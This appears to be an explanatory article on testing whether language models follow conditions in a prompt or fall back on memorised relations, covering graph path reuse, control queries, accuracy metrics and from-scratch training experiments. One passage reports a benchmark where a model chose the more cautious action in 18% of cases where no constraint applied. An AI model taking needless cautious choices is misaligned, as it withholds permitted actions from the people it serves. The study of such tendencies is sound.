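# Do language models follow the conditions in a prompt or answer from memorised relations?

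## Stored relations and conditions in the prompt

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. To produce an answer, software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into these probabilities, until the predictions fit a very large body of text. The weights usually stay fixed while people use the model, but the prompt, the text that a user or a program supplies, changes with every request.

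A model's answer can draw on two sources, its weights and the prompt. A model given the words "The capital of Hungary is" will probably continue with "Budapest" (an example from Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026, *Memory vs. Context?*). The prompt does not contain that answer, so it has to come from the weights. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls knowledge from the weights parametric and knowledge from the prompt contextual. A stored relation is a link from one item to another that the model learned in training and can reproduce without help from the prompt. A condition is a statement in the prompt that limits or changes which answers are correct.

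Problems arise when a condition in the prompt rules out the answer that a stored relation supplies. For example, a purchasing assistant may have learned that a certain firm sells a part, while the prompt allows orders only from a list that does not include that firm. A tester can find out by experiment whether the assistant follows the list or the relation it learned.

### Knowledge as a graph

Researchers often picture stored relations as a graph of nodes joined by edges. In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe next-token prediction as a search through an underlying graph G = (V, E). The nodes in V stand for entities or intermediate steps of reasoning, and an edge in E from one node to another means that the step between them is valid. A path from a start s to a target t is a sequence of nodes that begins with s and ends with t, with an edge from each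 node to the next. Edges have a direction, so a link from s to t does not imply one from t to s.

In an example adapted from their paper, the underlying graph links John to Kim, Kim to Scott, and John directly to Scott. The direct link appeared often in training, and the model has stored it. Both the direct path from John to Scott and the path through Kim are real, and the model readily produces the direct one.

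*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes an experiment whose training data covered every edge of one fixed graph, so that the model stored the whole graph in its weights. The path questions didn't list any edges, so the model had to answer from its weights. The paper contrasts this with earlier work in which each prompt listed the edges of a new graph.

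The graph is a simplification for deployed models. Dai and colleagues assume that an edge stays the same however someone words the question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can tell where the band Oasis played its first concert but cannot name the band when the question starts from the club. A directed graph can represent that asymmetry, but not the fact that models sometimes reproduce a link under one phrasing and miss it under another. In practice a stored relation is a matter of degree, and a tester has to establish how dependably the model reproduces each one.

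### The same question with and without conditions

A source-target query gives only a start and an end, as in "Find a path from John to Scott." The model has to answer from its weights, and "John to Scott" is correct. A constrained query adds conditions to the same question, as in "Use only these links: John to Kim, Kim to Scott. Find a path from John to Scott." The only correct answer is then "John to Kim to Scott". Dai and colleagues write the source-target query as q(s, t) and the constrained query as q(G<sub>I</sub>, s, t), where G<sub>I</sub> is a part of the underlying graph listed edge by edge in the prompt.

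If the model still answers "John to Scott", it has given a link that exists but the prompt does not allow. Dai and colleagues call this path reuse and saw it in small models early in training or with little training data.

Most constrained queries would not reveal the fault. If the prompt had listed the direct link along with the other two, "John to Scott" would have been correct, and a model that used the list and one that ignored it would have given the same answer. Suppose every stored answer in a set of queries is true and 90% of them also satisfy the conditions. A model that ignores every condition then scores 90%, and only the remaining 10% of the queries can show whether a model follows the conditions.

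Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, found that a model's ordinary accuracy can improve while it gets worse at following changes to the text in its prompt. They trained a small model by on-policy distillation, in which the small model writes its own answers and a larger one supervises them token by token. The training raised accuracy on questions about scientific papers from 49.0% to 52.4%. When the team edited the one fact in each paper on which the answer depended, however, accuracy was lower after training than before, at 39.2% compared with 44.5%. Among the questions that the model had answered correctly from the original paper, the share on which it kept the old answer after the edit rose from 20.1% to 35.8%.

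The proposed explanation is that each training question came with a single document. A model can then give the same answers whether it uses the document or relies on a learned preference, and nothing in the training data favours one strategy over the other.

Removing the key fact, like changing it, can make the two answers differ. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) proposes pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain the information needed for the answer. Without that information, the model should decline to answer, and a correct answer probably came from the weights. Xu and colleagues also tested deletion and found that the share of cases in which the model properly declined fell from 22.0% to 14.4% after the same training.

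### Restrictions and contradictions

Conditions either restrict the use of a stored relation or contradict it, and a test result means something different in each case. A restriction forbids using the relation but leaves it true. If the user says "Use only these links" and doesn't list John's direct link to Scott, that link still exists. A contradiction states something incompatible with the stored relation, such as that John and Scott have no direct link or that the capital of Poland is London.

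When a prompt restricts which links a model may use, an answer that relies on any other link is wrong, even if that link is real. The restriction is not a claim about the world, so it cannot turn out to be false. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) applies this rule to scientific citations. Its prompts list papers with their references, and the model has to decide whether a chain of listed citations connects one paper to another. If the list contains no such chain, the correct answer is no, even if the full citation record connects the two.

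When a prompt contradicts what a model has memorised, either may be correct. Fouilhé and colleagues point out that Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that match has an outdated fact, so it should follow a prompt that reports the result. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) describes the opposite case. In 2024 a search engine advised people to put glue in pizza sauce because it had retrieved a forum page containing a joke to that effect. The model would have done better to reject the retrieved text.

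Pham Van and Tran score a right answer +1, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 0, and consider only cases in which the prompt and the weights supply different answers. A policy of always following one source has an expected score of 2ρ − 1, where ρ is the share of those cases in which that source is right. Always following the prompt is therefore better than always following the weights only where the prompt is right more often, and that depends on where its text comes from. For example, following the prompt can be the better policy for checked company documents, and following the weights the better one for pages from the open web.

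The user can settle which source should count by naming it. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) separate tasks that call for the passage alone, the model's own knowledge, or both. A contradiction in a passage-only task works much like a restriction, since the user has asked what follows from the passage, not whether it is true. The wording of the task has a large effect. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) found that five deployed models followed a contradicting statement almost always when told to use only the document, and in 6–71% of cases when told to use their own knowledge. A rate of following the prompt therefore means little without the wording of the task. Such a rate also misses answers that choose one side and point out the disagreement, which made up roughly a third of responses in *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026).

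The word "only" matters for the same reason. If a prompt mentions John's link to Kim and Kim's link to Scott, and then asks how John is connected to Scott, it doesn't restrict the answer to those links. The list could be incomplete, so "directly" would be a fair reply. Dai and colleagues' prompts don't include such a word because their models learned from millions of training examples that a path must stay within the list. A deployed model has had no such training on the tester's format, so the prompt has to state the rule.

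### Other causes of a wrong answer

Suppose a model answers "John to Scott" although the prompt restricts it to the route through Kim. The stored link is an obvious cause, but three others can produce the same answer, so a test has to rule them out before anyone can attribute the answer to the stored link.

The model may never have stored the relation. The question itself names John and Scott, so a model that has learned nothing about either could still connect the two names. Missing knowledge can also make a model appear to follow the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models false statements and found that some small ones almost never answered with the true author of a book. But GPT-2 and the smaller models in Pythia, a family built for research, got no authors right even without a false statement in the prompt, so they had no stored answer to set aside. Larger models can store a fact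 and still fail to recall it. Calderon and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 have stored 95–98% of the facts in their benchmark but fail to recall 25–33% of the facts unless they first write out intermediate reasoning. The source-target query therefore has to run under the same settings as the constrained one, with reasoning on in both or off in both.

The model may be unable to carry out the search. Current deployed models can easily find a route through one intermediate person, but longer routes are harder. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models lists of edges and asked for a path between two nodes. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 99% on an older benchmark of easy graphs, but performance dropped abruptly once the graphs required a deeper search. The newer models in Tran and Saparov's citation test show the same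 weakness. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 83–87% with up to 16 papers on the path and fell to 59% at 32, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 75% at 8 papers to 54% at 32. The papers in that test appeared after the models' training data ended, so stored citations are unlikely to explain the errors. Small models trained from scratch can reach their limit much sooner. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that such models can learn to search with suitable training data but struggle more as graphs get larger, and that making the model bigger does not help.

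The model may also have misread the condition. In *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) gave reasoning models a list of friendships and asked them to assign shirt colours so that no two friends wore the same colour. They also posed the puzzle as a mathematical graph. All the models whose reasoning they could read sometimes relied on a link that was not on the list. In the mathematical version, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly declared 39 puzzles impossible, and 33 of those verdicts would have been right if the links it invented had existed. The models had not learned these links in training, so an unlisted link in an answer is not by itself evidence of a stored relation.

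A third version of the question helps to tell the causes apart. It repeats the constrained query with the same layout of links, but uses invented names that the model cannot have learned anything about.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Source-target query | Constrained query | Constrained query with invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored relation overrides the condition | "John to Scott" | "John to Scott" | Correct path |
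| Relation never stored | No dependable answer | "John to Scott", by joining the two names | The same kind of error |
| Search too hard | "John to Scott" | Wrong path or none | Wrong path or none |
| Condition misread | "John to Scott" | Path with an unlisted link | Often an unlisted link as well |

The effect of a stored relation is not always easy to separate from a failure to read a condition in the prompt. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the models had answered the plain question correctly, they repeated that answer, here Madrid, in 37–71% of cases. They did so more often when they had been more confident of the original answer, so the strength of the stored relation probably plays a part, although a failure to read the word "not" could produce the same error.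 Using invented names would remove the error without showing which of the two caused it.

The model's written reasoning can help explain such cases. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) sorts failures to follow conflicting instructions into three kinds: the reasoning omits or misstates an instruction, it weighs the instructions wrongly, or it reaches the right decision but the final answer doesn't follow it. This reasoning is useful evidence but not conclusive, since it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

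These comparisons let a tester estimate how often a given model follows a stored relation instead of a condition in the prompt. To judge whether the model is fit for a task, the tester also needs to know how often the task's conditions rule out the stored answer. Augenstein reports that contradictions are rare in the documents that real search systems retrieve, and that artificial tests exaggerate their effect. If a model breaks the condition in 20% of the cases where it rules out the stored answer, and those cases make up one request in fifty, the model answers 0.4% of all requests wrongly for this reason. The same 20% rate could make a large share of the purchasing assistant's orders wrong, because its list may exclude most of the firms it has learned about.

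## Writing and scoring queries with and without conditions

A useful condition rules out the answer the model would otherwise give, so a tester first has to find out what the model has stored. Each query with a condition then needs control versions, and the scoring has to separate stored answers from other mistakes.

### Finding out what the model has stored

On a graph, the tester asks a source-target query for each pair of nodes that a path connects and records the exact path the model gives, because several paths may be correct and the condition must break the one the model usually gives. Asking each query several times shows how consistent the answer is. If a model gives one path in half of its attempts and another in the rest, a condition that breaks the first path conflicts with only half of its answers.

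Researchers can also check single links. Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, gave small transformers one node and recorded which nodes they predicted next. They measured precision, the share of predicted neighbours that were real, and recall, the share of real neighbours that the model predicted. Precision was consistently high. Low recall would do less harm in a test of conditions, because the constrained query lists the links that the correct answer needs.

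For facts, the equivalent of a source-target query is a closed-book question, which is asked without a passage to read. One correct reply is weak evidence of a stored relation, since the model may have guessed or may answer differently under another wording. To filter out such cases, Sun and colleagues take questions with at least two candidate answers and ask the model, yes or no, whether each candidate is correct. They ask about each candidate separately, in several wordings, and use greedy decoding, which always takes the model's most likely reply. They keep a belief in the test only if the model accepts the same answer under every wording and rejects the alternative.

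The rejection matters because models tend to answer yes to whatever a yes/no question suggests. For example, one question in the set asks for the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai. If a model answers yes to both fishing and "IT, medicine, engineering, trading", it has no settled answer that a passage could contradict.

The filter kept 177 of about 13,700 questions for OLMo2-7B, 2,893 for Mistral-7B and 6,217 for Qwen2.5-7B, although the three models are similar in size. It kept 7,250 for GPT-5.2. Sun and colleagues treat the retained questions as a conservative lower bound on what each model believes. Because each model is tested on a different set of questions, a difference between two models' scores may come from the questions. A fairer comparison would use only the questions kept for both models, which would leave at most 177 for any comparison with OLMo2-7B.

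A model may not repeat an answer that passed the filter when the question is put in the test's format. Mistral-7B chose that answer only about 63% of the time when the question became multiple choice, even though the instructions were to use its own knowledge and the passage supported the answer. GPT-5.2 did so 89% of the time. Sun and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on questions that a model always answered correctly in the new format, and the main trends held. A tester can avoid the problem by asking the closed-book question in the same format and with the same answer options as the constrained one.

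A model may have stored a relation even if it fails a closed-book question about it. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) describes a method that restricts a model's answers to names from a curated list. This substantially raised the scores of open models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, so ordinary free answers understate what such models have stored. Similarly, Fouilhé and colleagues tested small models that could not name any book's author and found that they preferred the true author to a random one at least half of the time. The lower end of that range is weak evidence, since guessing would also be right half of the time. A strict filter is still suitable for selecting test questions, but it cannot establish that a topic is safe from the influence of memorised relations, because relations that fail the filter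 may still affect answers.

### Writing the condition

Suppose a graph has four links, A→B, B→D, A→C and C→D, where the letters stand for names the model has learned. A source-target query from A to D has two correct answers, "A B D" and "A C D", and the model consistently gives "A B D". The tester then writes a prompt that lists A→B, A→C and C→D, leaves out B→D, and tells the model to use only the listed links. The model's usual answer is now wrong, and only "A C D" is correct.

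On a graph, a short program can confirm that a list breaks the stored path and leaves another one open, but people have to check conditions written in ordinary language. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of everyday scenarios in which one small edit should reverse the sensible choice. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes an obstacle, because a person can carry a lamp. Five raters judged each version, and the team kept a scenario only if at least four agreed on the action in every version. Of 141 candidates, 100 passed this and the other checks. The team also audited 100 pairs from its earlier, looser benchmark and found that only 4 differed by a minimal edit.

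A false statement contradicts the stored answer only if it names something incompatible with that answer. Fouilhé and colleagues used the capitals of other countries as false answers and dropped any pair in which the substitute was also correct. Without that step, a model could be right whether it gave its stored answer or followed the prompt.

Some conditions require knowledge that the prompt does not supply. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt about a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", with Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the options. A model can use this condition to rule out Einstein only if it knows who formulated the theory. The paper's test therefore includes separate closed-book questions about the facts that decide each case. If the model answers those correctly and still picks Einstein,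 the error is probably not due to ignorance of the deciding fact. Where possible, it is simpler to put everything the model needs into the prompt.

### Control versions of each query

The query from A to D needs at least four versions.

| Version | Links in the prompt | Correct answer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-target query | None | "A B D" or "A C D" | Shows which path the model has stored |
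| Constrained query | A→B, A→C, C→D | "A C D" | Shows whether the model gives up the stored path |
| Harmless condition | A→B, B→D, A→C | "A B D" | Shows whether a list of links causes errors by itself |
| Invented names | The constrained list, renamed | The renamed "A C D" | Shows whether the model can find the route without stored links |

The harmless condition leaves out C→D, which the stored path does not use, so the stored answer remains correct. The prompt has the same length and instruction as the constrained query, so errors here suggest that the model has trouble with the format. This version also detects a model that habitually avoids the obvious route, which would answer every constrained query correctly without using the list.

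Li and colleagues found this kind of habit in deployed models. They define selectivity as S = p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>R</sub>, where p<sub>A</sub> is the probability that the model chooses the more cautious action when the constraint applies and p<sub>R</sub> is the probability that it does so after an edit removes the constraint. A model that ignores the constraint scores 0 even if it always makes the cautious choice. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of ten models in tests where the constraint applied, choosing correctly in nearly all of them. But it also made the cautious choice in 18% of the tests where the constraint was absent, and it ranked fourth when scored on both versions. On the graph, the same measure is the share of "A C D" answers when B→D is missing minus the share when C→D is missing.

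When a tester adds a sentence to a prompt instead of replacing one, the control prompt should have an added sentence too. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, compared prompts that stated a condition outright with prompts that had a neutral sentence of similar length in the same place. Stating the condition raised accuracy by 29 percentage points more than the neutral sentence did for Llama-4, but by only 2 points more for Gemini 3 Pro. Without the neutral version, an improvement caused by the extra text alone would have looked like a response to the condition.

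Tests with passages can use a similar set of prompts. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) puts each question in four prompts: one without a passage, one with the original passage, one with that passage edited to give a different answer, and one with a passage from a different question. The unrelated passage shows how much adding any text moves the model away from its stored answer.

#### Invented names

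An invented name has to look real but refer to nothing. *PhantomBench* (2026) builds such names by recombining words and parts of words from real ones, and drops any that appear in a very large collection of web text. Related names also have to match. In Gu, Bhat and colleagues' *SynthWorlds* (2025), if Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Numbers have to be consistent and plausible too, so the rules in Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues' *MemoReason* (2026) keep dates in order, make parts add up to their totals and prevent a historical figure from living to 800. An AI system drafted the questions and answers for *MemoReason*, and people had to correct almost half of them.

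A closed-book run, in which the model answers without the documents, tests whether the renaming has worked. If it has, the model should do no better than chance on questions about the invented people and places.

Interpreting the results is harder, because familiar names help models even when there is no stored answer to recall. Tighidet and colleagues gave nine models the same reasoning questions about real and fully renamed documents. When renaming changed the answer, every model scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on the renamed version. Gu and colleagues call the difference in performance between real and invented names the knowledge advantage gap. They point out that if a model is tested only on invented names and fails, the task may be too hard, or the model may lack background knowledge that it usually relies on.

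Real names in a constrained query can therefore make the text easier for the model to handle, because they are familiar, but the stored relation also biases the model towards the wrong answer. If a model scores 80% with both real and replacement names, these effects may have cancelled out. The harmless condition helps separate them because it keeps the real names but removes the conflict. The tester should also rename everything or nothing. Tighidet and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they replaced up to half of the names and numbers, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. This is probably because a half-renamed document makes false claims about things the model still recognises.

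#### Search length and leakage

In the example, the stored path and the permitted path both have two links. If the permitted path had six, a wrong answer could mean only that the model failed to search that far. Such a difference in length is easy to create by accident. Dai and colleagues train their models on shortest paths, and removing a link from one often leaves only longer paths. A tester can choose pairs with several routes of equal length or report results separately for each length.

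The test should also exclude anything the model could have memorised whole. Dai and colleagues use 90% of their samples for training and keep 10% for testing. They then remove any test path whose nodes appear in the same order in a training path, so training on "A C D F" would exclude "A C D" from the test. Their smaller graph has ten nodes, so it has at most 90 pairs of start and target, yet it yields nearly four million training samples. The same list of links must often occur with several questions. Splitting by sample can therefore put the same list in both training and test. Holding out whole lists would be stricter.

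Nobody outside the developer can make such a split for a deployed model, so outside testers can generate new items for each test instead. Tighidet and colleagues designed their templates for this, with ten renamed variants of every question and the option of making more.

### The three accuracies

For scoring, Dai and colleagues write a constrained query from s to t as q = (s, t, C), where C is the set of conditions. In their experiments, the conditions come from the edge list of a subgraph G<sub>I</sub>, which they make by selecting some nodes of the underlying graph G and then some of the edges between them.

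Two indicators judge each predicted path P. I<sub>path</sub>(P, G) is 1 if every step of the path is a link in G and 0 otherwise. I<sub>cond</sub>(P, C) is 1 if the path satisfies the conditions and 0 otherwise. With Q as the set of constrained queries and |Q| as their number, the definitions are:

local accuracy = (1/|Q|) · Σ<sub>q∈Q</sub> I<sub>path</sub>(P<sub>q</sub>, G) · I<sub>cond</sub>(P<sub>q</sub>, C<sub>q</sub>)

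exist accuracy = (1/|Q|) · Σ<sub>q∈Q</sub> I<sub>path</sub>(P<sub>q</sub>, G)

global accuracy = (1/|V<sub>reach</sub>|) · Σ<sub>(u,v)∈V<sub>reach</sub></sub> I<sub>path</sub>(P<sub>u→v</sub>, G)

V<sub>reach</sub> is the set of all pairs of different nodes (u, v) for which G contains a path from u to v. The four-link example has five such pairs: A to B, A to C, A to D, B to D and C to D. A model that gives a real path for four of these five pairs has a global accuracy of 0.8.

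Local accuracy cannot exceed exist accuracy, because it applies one more requirement to the same answers. Global accuracy shows whether the model has stored the graph at all. It comes from different prompts, so it may be higher or lower than the other two, and subtracting it from either one has no clear meaning.

Suppose a tester runs 100 constrained queries built like the one from A to D, each with a link missing from the stored path, and gets these answers:

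| Answer | Number | Real path in G | Satisfies the conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A C D" | 62 | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| "A B D" | 30 | Yes | No | Path reuse |
| "A D" | 8 | No | No | Invented link |

Local accuracy is 62/100, or 0.62, and exist accuracy is (62 + 30)/100, or 0.92. The gap of 0.30 is the share of answers that reuse a real path but violate the conditions. The remaining 0.08 fail in a different way. The answer "A D" could be path compression, where the model skips B, or the model could have just joined the two names in the question.

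The gap measures path reuse only if the forbidden paths are the stored ones. In a graph with dozens of routes, a model could misread the list and use a real link that isn't on it, and exist accuracy would count that answer too. The tester should therefore compare each forbidden path with the path the same model gave for the source-target query. If only 20 of the 30 match, 20% is the better estimate of reuse.

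The program that applies these formulas also needs to check that each path starts and ends in the right place, because a path such as "A B" contains only a real link but never reaches D. Queries for which the list leaves no path need a separate score, since the correct reply is that no path exists and the formulas do not cover that reply.

An observed rate of 30% on 100 independent queries has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 40%. The interval is wider if many queries share a graph or a document, because their errors tend to occur together. Tighidet and colleagues account for this by bootstrapping whole documents. They repeatedly draw documents at random, with replacement, and recalculate the result from all the questions in each draw.

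### Scoring answers to factual questions

When a prompt contradicts a stored fact, the model can give the prompt's answer, its stored answer, or neither. The context-following rate is the number of prompt answers divided by the number of tests. If 100 tests produce 55 prompt answers, 25 stored answers and 20 others, the rate is 0.55. Leaving out the others would raise it to 0.69. Marking each answer only as right or wrong would give a failure rate of 45%, which readers could wrongly attribute entirely to stored answers.

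Most of a model's wrong answers can differ from the memorised one. Tighidet and colleagues replaced the names of real people and companies in their documents, which left little that could trigger the original answer. Only 1.0–3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions reproduced the answer from the original document. Memorised answers may account for many more of the errors when a prompt keeps the real names, but this can only be seen by counting them separately from other errors.

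Fouilhé and colleagues used two common methods to classify answers automatically. In the first, they let the model write up to ten tokens and searched the text for the stored answer or the prompt's answer. In the second, they calculated the probability that the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the prompt and took the more probable one. The two methods' estimates of how often models produced the stored answer had a correlation of about 0.98. For the prompt's answer the correlation was only about 0.73, mainly because models sometimes wrote a third answer, which the second method cannot record.

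Text matching therefore suits a test that needs all three outcomes. But a match does not show what the sentence means; for example, "Warsaw, although the text says London" contains both names. A model that begins with a preamble may also use up its ten tokens before it answers. Comparing probabilities avoids both problems, but most commercial services restrict access to them. It also measures the model's preference right after the prompt, before a reasoning model has done any reasoning. Long names can be at a disadvantage, since a name's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The correlation of 0.98 between the methods means that they rank results similarly, but their rates may still differ.

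Longer free-text answers usually have to be read to be scored, and testers often use another language model to do this. That is risky in this kind of test because the judge has memorised relations of its own and may score by them. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that recommends motor oil for toothache and says that most tooth pain can be treated at home. The question was whether home treatment is possible, and the expected answer, based on the passage, was yes. When a response repeated the passage, GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, agreement between GPT-4o and human annotators was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement among the humans was 0.90.

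Better instructions to the judge do not fully solve this. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), none of four prompting strategies stopped GPT-4o from relying on its own knowledge when the reference answer contradicted it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped when the altered reference was plausible but hurt when it was random. Telling the judge about the condition can also cause errors. In the couch-and-lamp benchmark, a judge that was told the condition marked nearly every correct answer as wrong in the versions without it.

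A safer method is to restrict the answer to a form that a simple program can read. The couch-and-lamp prompts required "Answer: A" or "Answer: B" on the first line and varied in which action came first. At least 99.3% of responses contained a readable choice. However, a test with only two options can't record a third outcome. Sun and colleagues offered four options, including the stored answer, the passage's answer and others that matched neither. If a tester uses free text, people should check a sample of the judge's decisions, mostly from cases where the prompt contradicts something widely known.

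### Stored answers that satisfy the conditions by luck

Many tests choose the links in the prompt at random instead of removing one from the stored path. Some stored paths then remain complete, and a model that ignores the list gets credit for them. If each link stays in the list with probability 0.6, a stored path of three links remains complete with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. A model that answers every query from memory would then satisfy the conditions about 22% of the time.

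The figure rises if the tester keeps only solvable queries, because a query is always solvable when its stored path survives. Suppose the graph has exactly two paths of three links each, with no link in common. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − (1 − 0.216)², or about 0.385. The stored path is then intact in 0.216/0.385, or 56%, of solvable queries, so a local accuracy of 0.56 would not be evidence that the model reads the list.

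The four-link example shows the same effect without any probabilities. Its four links can form 16 different lists. Seven of these leave a route from A to D, and four of those seven contain both links in "A B D". Only the other three can show whether a model that has stored "A B D" follows the prompt.

To measure the baseline for a real test, the tester scores the model's answers to the source-target queries as though they were answers to the constrained queries. This gives the local accuracy that the model would get by ignoring every condition. It is then best to report results only for queries in which the stored path is broken. If a publication gives only totals, a reader can make a rough correction by dividing the gap between exist and local accuracy by the share of queries with a broken path. In the example with two routes, that share is 44%, so a gap of 0.30 over all queries would mean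 that the model reused its stored path in about 68% of the queries with a broken path, which are the only ones where reuse can be detected.

### From a test score to an error rate in use

In use, most requests may contain no condition that changes the answer, so overall accuracy can be high even if the model often ignores such conditions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests contain one, and the model ignores it in 15 of them and answers wrongly. If it answers the other 950 requests correctly, its overall accuracy is 98.5%, although it fails on 30% of the requests where the condition matters.

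To estimate the error rate for a given task, the tester needs three quantities. Let f be the share of requests in which a condition rules out the stored answer, v the share of those in which the model gives a wrong answer, and w the error rate on all other requests. The overall error rate is then

f · v + (1 − f) · w

With f = 0.05, v = 0.30 and w = 0, the result is the 1.5% above. The last term can easily outweigh the first. If the model wrongly applied conditions in 2% of the other 950 requests, it would make 19 more errors, compared with the 15 it made by ignoring conditions. A change that makes a model follow conditions more often can therefore raise the total number of errors, which we can detect by testing the harmless version of each query.

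The constrained queries give v and the harmless ones help estimate w, but f has to come from the task itself. A tester can sample real requests, delete the condition from each, run the model, and count how often its answer breaks the deleted condition. If this happens in 20 of 400 requests, the estimate of f is 5%, with a 95% range of about 3.3% to 7.6%. If v is 30%, with a range of 22% to 40%, multiplying the two low ends together and the two high ends together gives a range of about 7 to 30 errors per 1,000 requests. That may be precise enough to reject a model for placing orders, but not to compare two similar models.

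If the condition changes the answer in 5% of ordinary requests, it takes about 2,000 requests to find 100 such cases. It therefore makes sense to write these cases deliberately and use real requests mainly to estimate how common they are. A model that breaks no conditions in 100 independent queries could still have a true failure rate of about 3%.

The calculation also assumes that v is the same in the test and in use. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rewording the question alone could change the rate at which a model gave its stored answer by up to 95 percentage points. The test prompts should therefore copy the instructions, length and layout of the real ones. They should also involve relations that the model knows about as well as those in the real prompts. A purchasing assistant that ignores its list for famous suppliers may follow it for obscure ones, and a test that used only famous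 names would overstate its errors.

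## Running the test on models trained from scratch

A tester can only estimate which relations a deployed model has stored. Researchers who train a small model on a known graph generate all of its training data, so they know everything it could have stored. They can also save copies of the weights (checkpoints) during training and run the same queries on each one to see which the model learns first, the relations or how to use conditions. Path-finding suits such experiments because, as *The Coverage Principle* (2025) points out, researchers can adjust the task's difficulty by changing the shape of the graph and the length of the paths.

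### The path reuse experiment

Dai and colleagues generated an Erdős–Rényi graph with 10 nodes, in which each possible link exists with probability 0.4, independently of the others. They enumerated 225,808 subgraphs and wrote 3,982,697 training samples, about 18 per subgraph. Each sample is a single sequence containing the list of links in the subgraph, the start, the target and a correct path. The nodes are bare symbols, so the model cannot use outside knowledge about them.

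The team then trained a six-layer transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, from random weights. It had the architecture of Llama 2, a model family from Meta. One run used 20% of the samples (about 800,000) and another used 0.1% (about 4,000). The team tracked global, exist and local accuracy during both runs.

In the 20% run, the model learned the underlying graph first. Early in training, it often broke the conditions but used links that existed in the graph. Local accuracy rose later, as the model began to keep its paths within the list. Dai and colleagues conclude that it eventually learned to search the subgraphs, although a gap between global and local accuracy remained.

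In the 0.1% run, the model did not reach that point. Global and exist accuracy were high, but performance on the constrained test queries stopped improving despite further training. Late in the run, exist accuracy slowly fell and global accuracy became unstable. Dai and colleagues interpret this as the start of overfitting to particular paths, which they link to path compression.

The smaller run may have failed because its dataset had too few examples of how a list changes the answer. Ten nodes allow at most 90 one-way links and 90 pairs of start and target, so 4,000 samples cover each pair at least 44 times on average, which is plenty for memorising the graph. But they contain at most 4,000 of the 225,808 lists, or less than 2%. The experiment doesn't show whether the model needed more samples or more varied lists. Comparing 70,000 samples drawn from 4,000 lists with 70,000 samples that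 each have a different list could test this.

High exist accuracy is good evidence that the model used stored links. If it had ignored the list and joined nodes at random, each link would have been real with a probability of about 0.4, and a two-link path with a probability of 0.16. The evidence that it repeated whole stored paths is weaker, because Dai and colleagues do not report how many forbidden paths matched the model's source-target answers.

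The experiment also used only one ten-node graph. In *Graph for LLM (3)* (2026), a blog post about the paper's acceptance at the machine learning conference ICML, first author Xinnan Dai calls the paper "a bit rushed" and regrets that some details lack polish.

### Why a falling loss does not show that a model follows conditions

In the 0.1% run, the loss kept falling on both the training and the validation data, but test accuracy did not change. The loss for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, and training minimises the average loss.

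Suppose the stored path goes from A to B, but the list requires a step from A to C. Early in training, the model gives B a probability of 0.70 and C a probability of 0.20, so the loss on this token is −ln 0.20, or 1.61. Later it gives B 0.55 and C 0.40, which lowers the loss by more than 40%, to 0.92. But B is still the most likely token, and the model still breaks the condition.

The average also includes many tokens that have nothing to do with following conditions, such as the first node of every path, which repeats the start. If the loss also covers the list of links, as it does in ordinary next-token training, a model can lower it by memorising which links exist in the underlying graph, even if it never uses a list to choose a path. A validation set built the same way has the same weakness.

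Anyone training such a model should therefore measure local accuracy at every checkpoint, using only queries whose list breaks the stored path. Benchmark scores can't replace this measurement. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. It reports that the models' reliance on the prompt first rose and then fell, even as scores on standard benchmarks kept rising.

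### Whether the stored graph always comes first

Dai and colleagues argue from the ten-node run that models learn the graph before they learn to use conditions. The results were less clear in an earlier experiment from 2025, in which the same group trained five-layer models with the GPT-2 architecture on graphs of 10 and 50 nodes and tracked the same accuracies.

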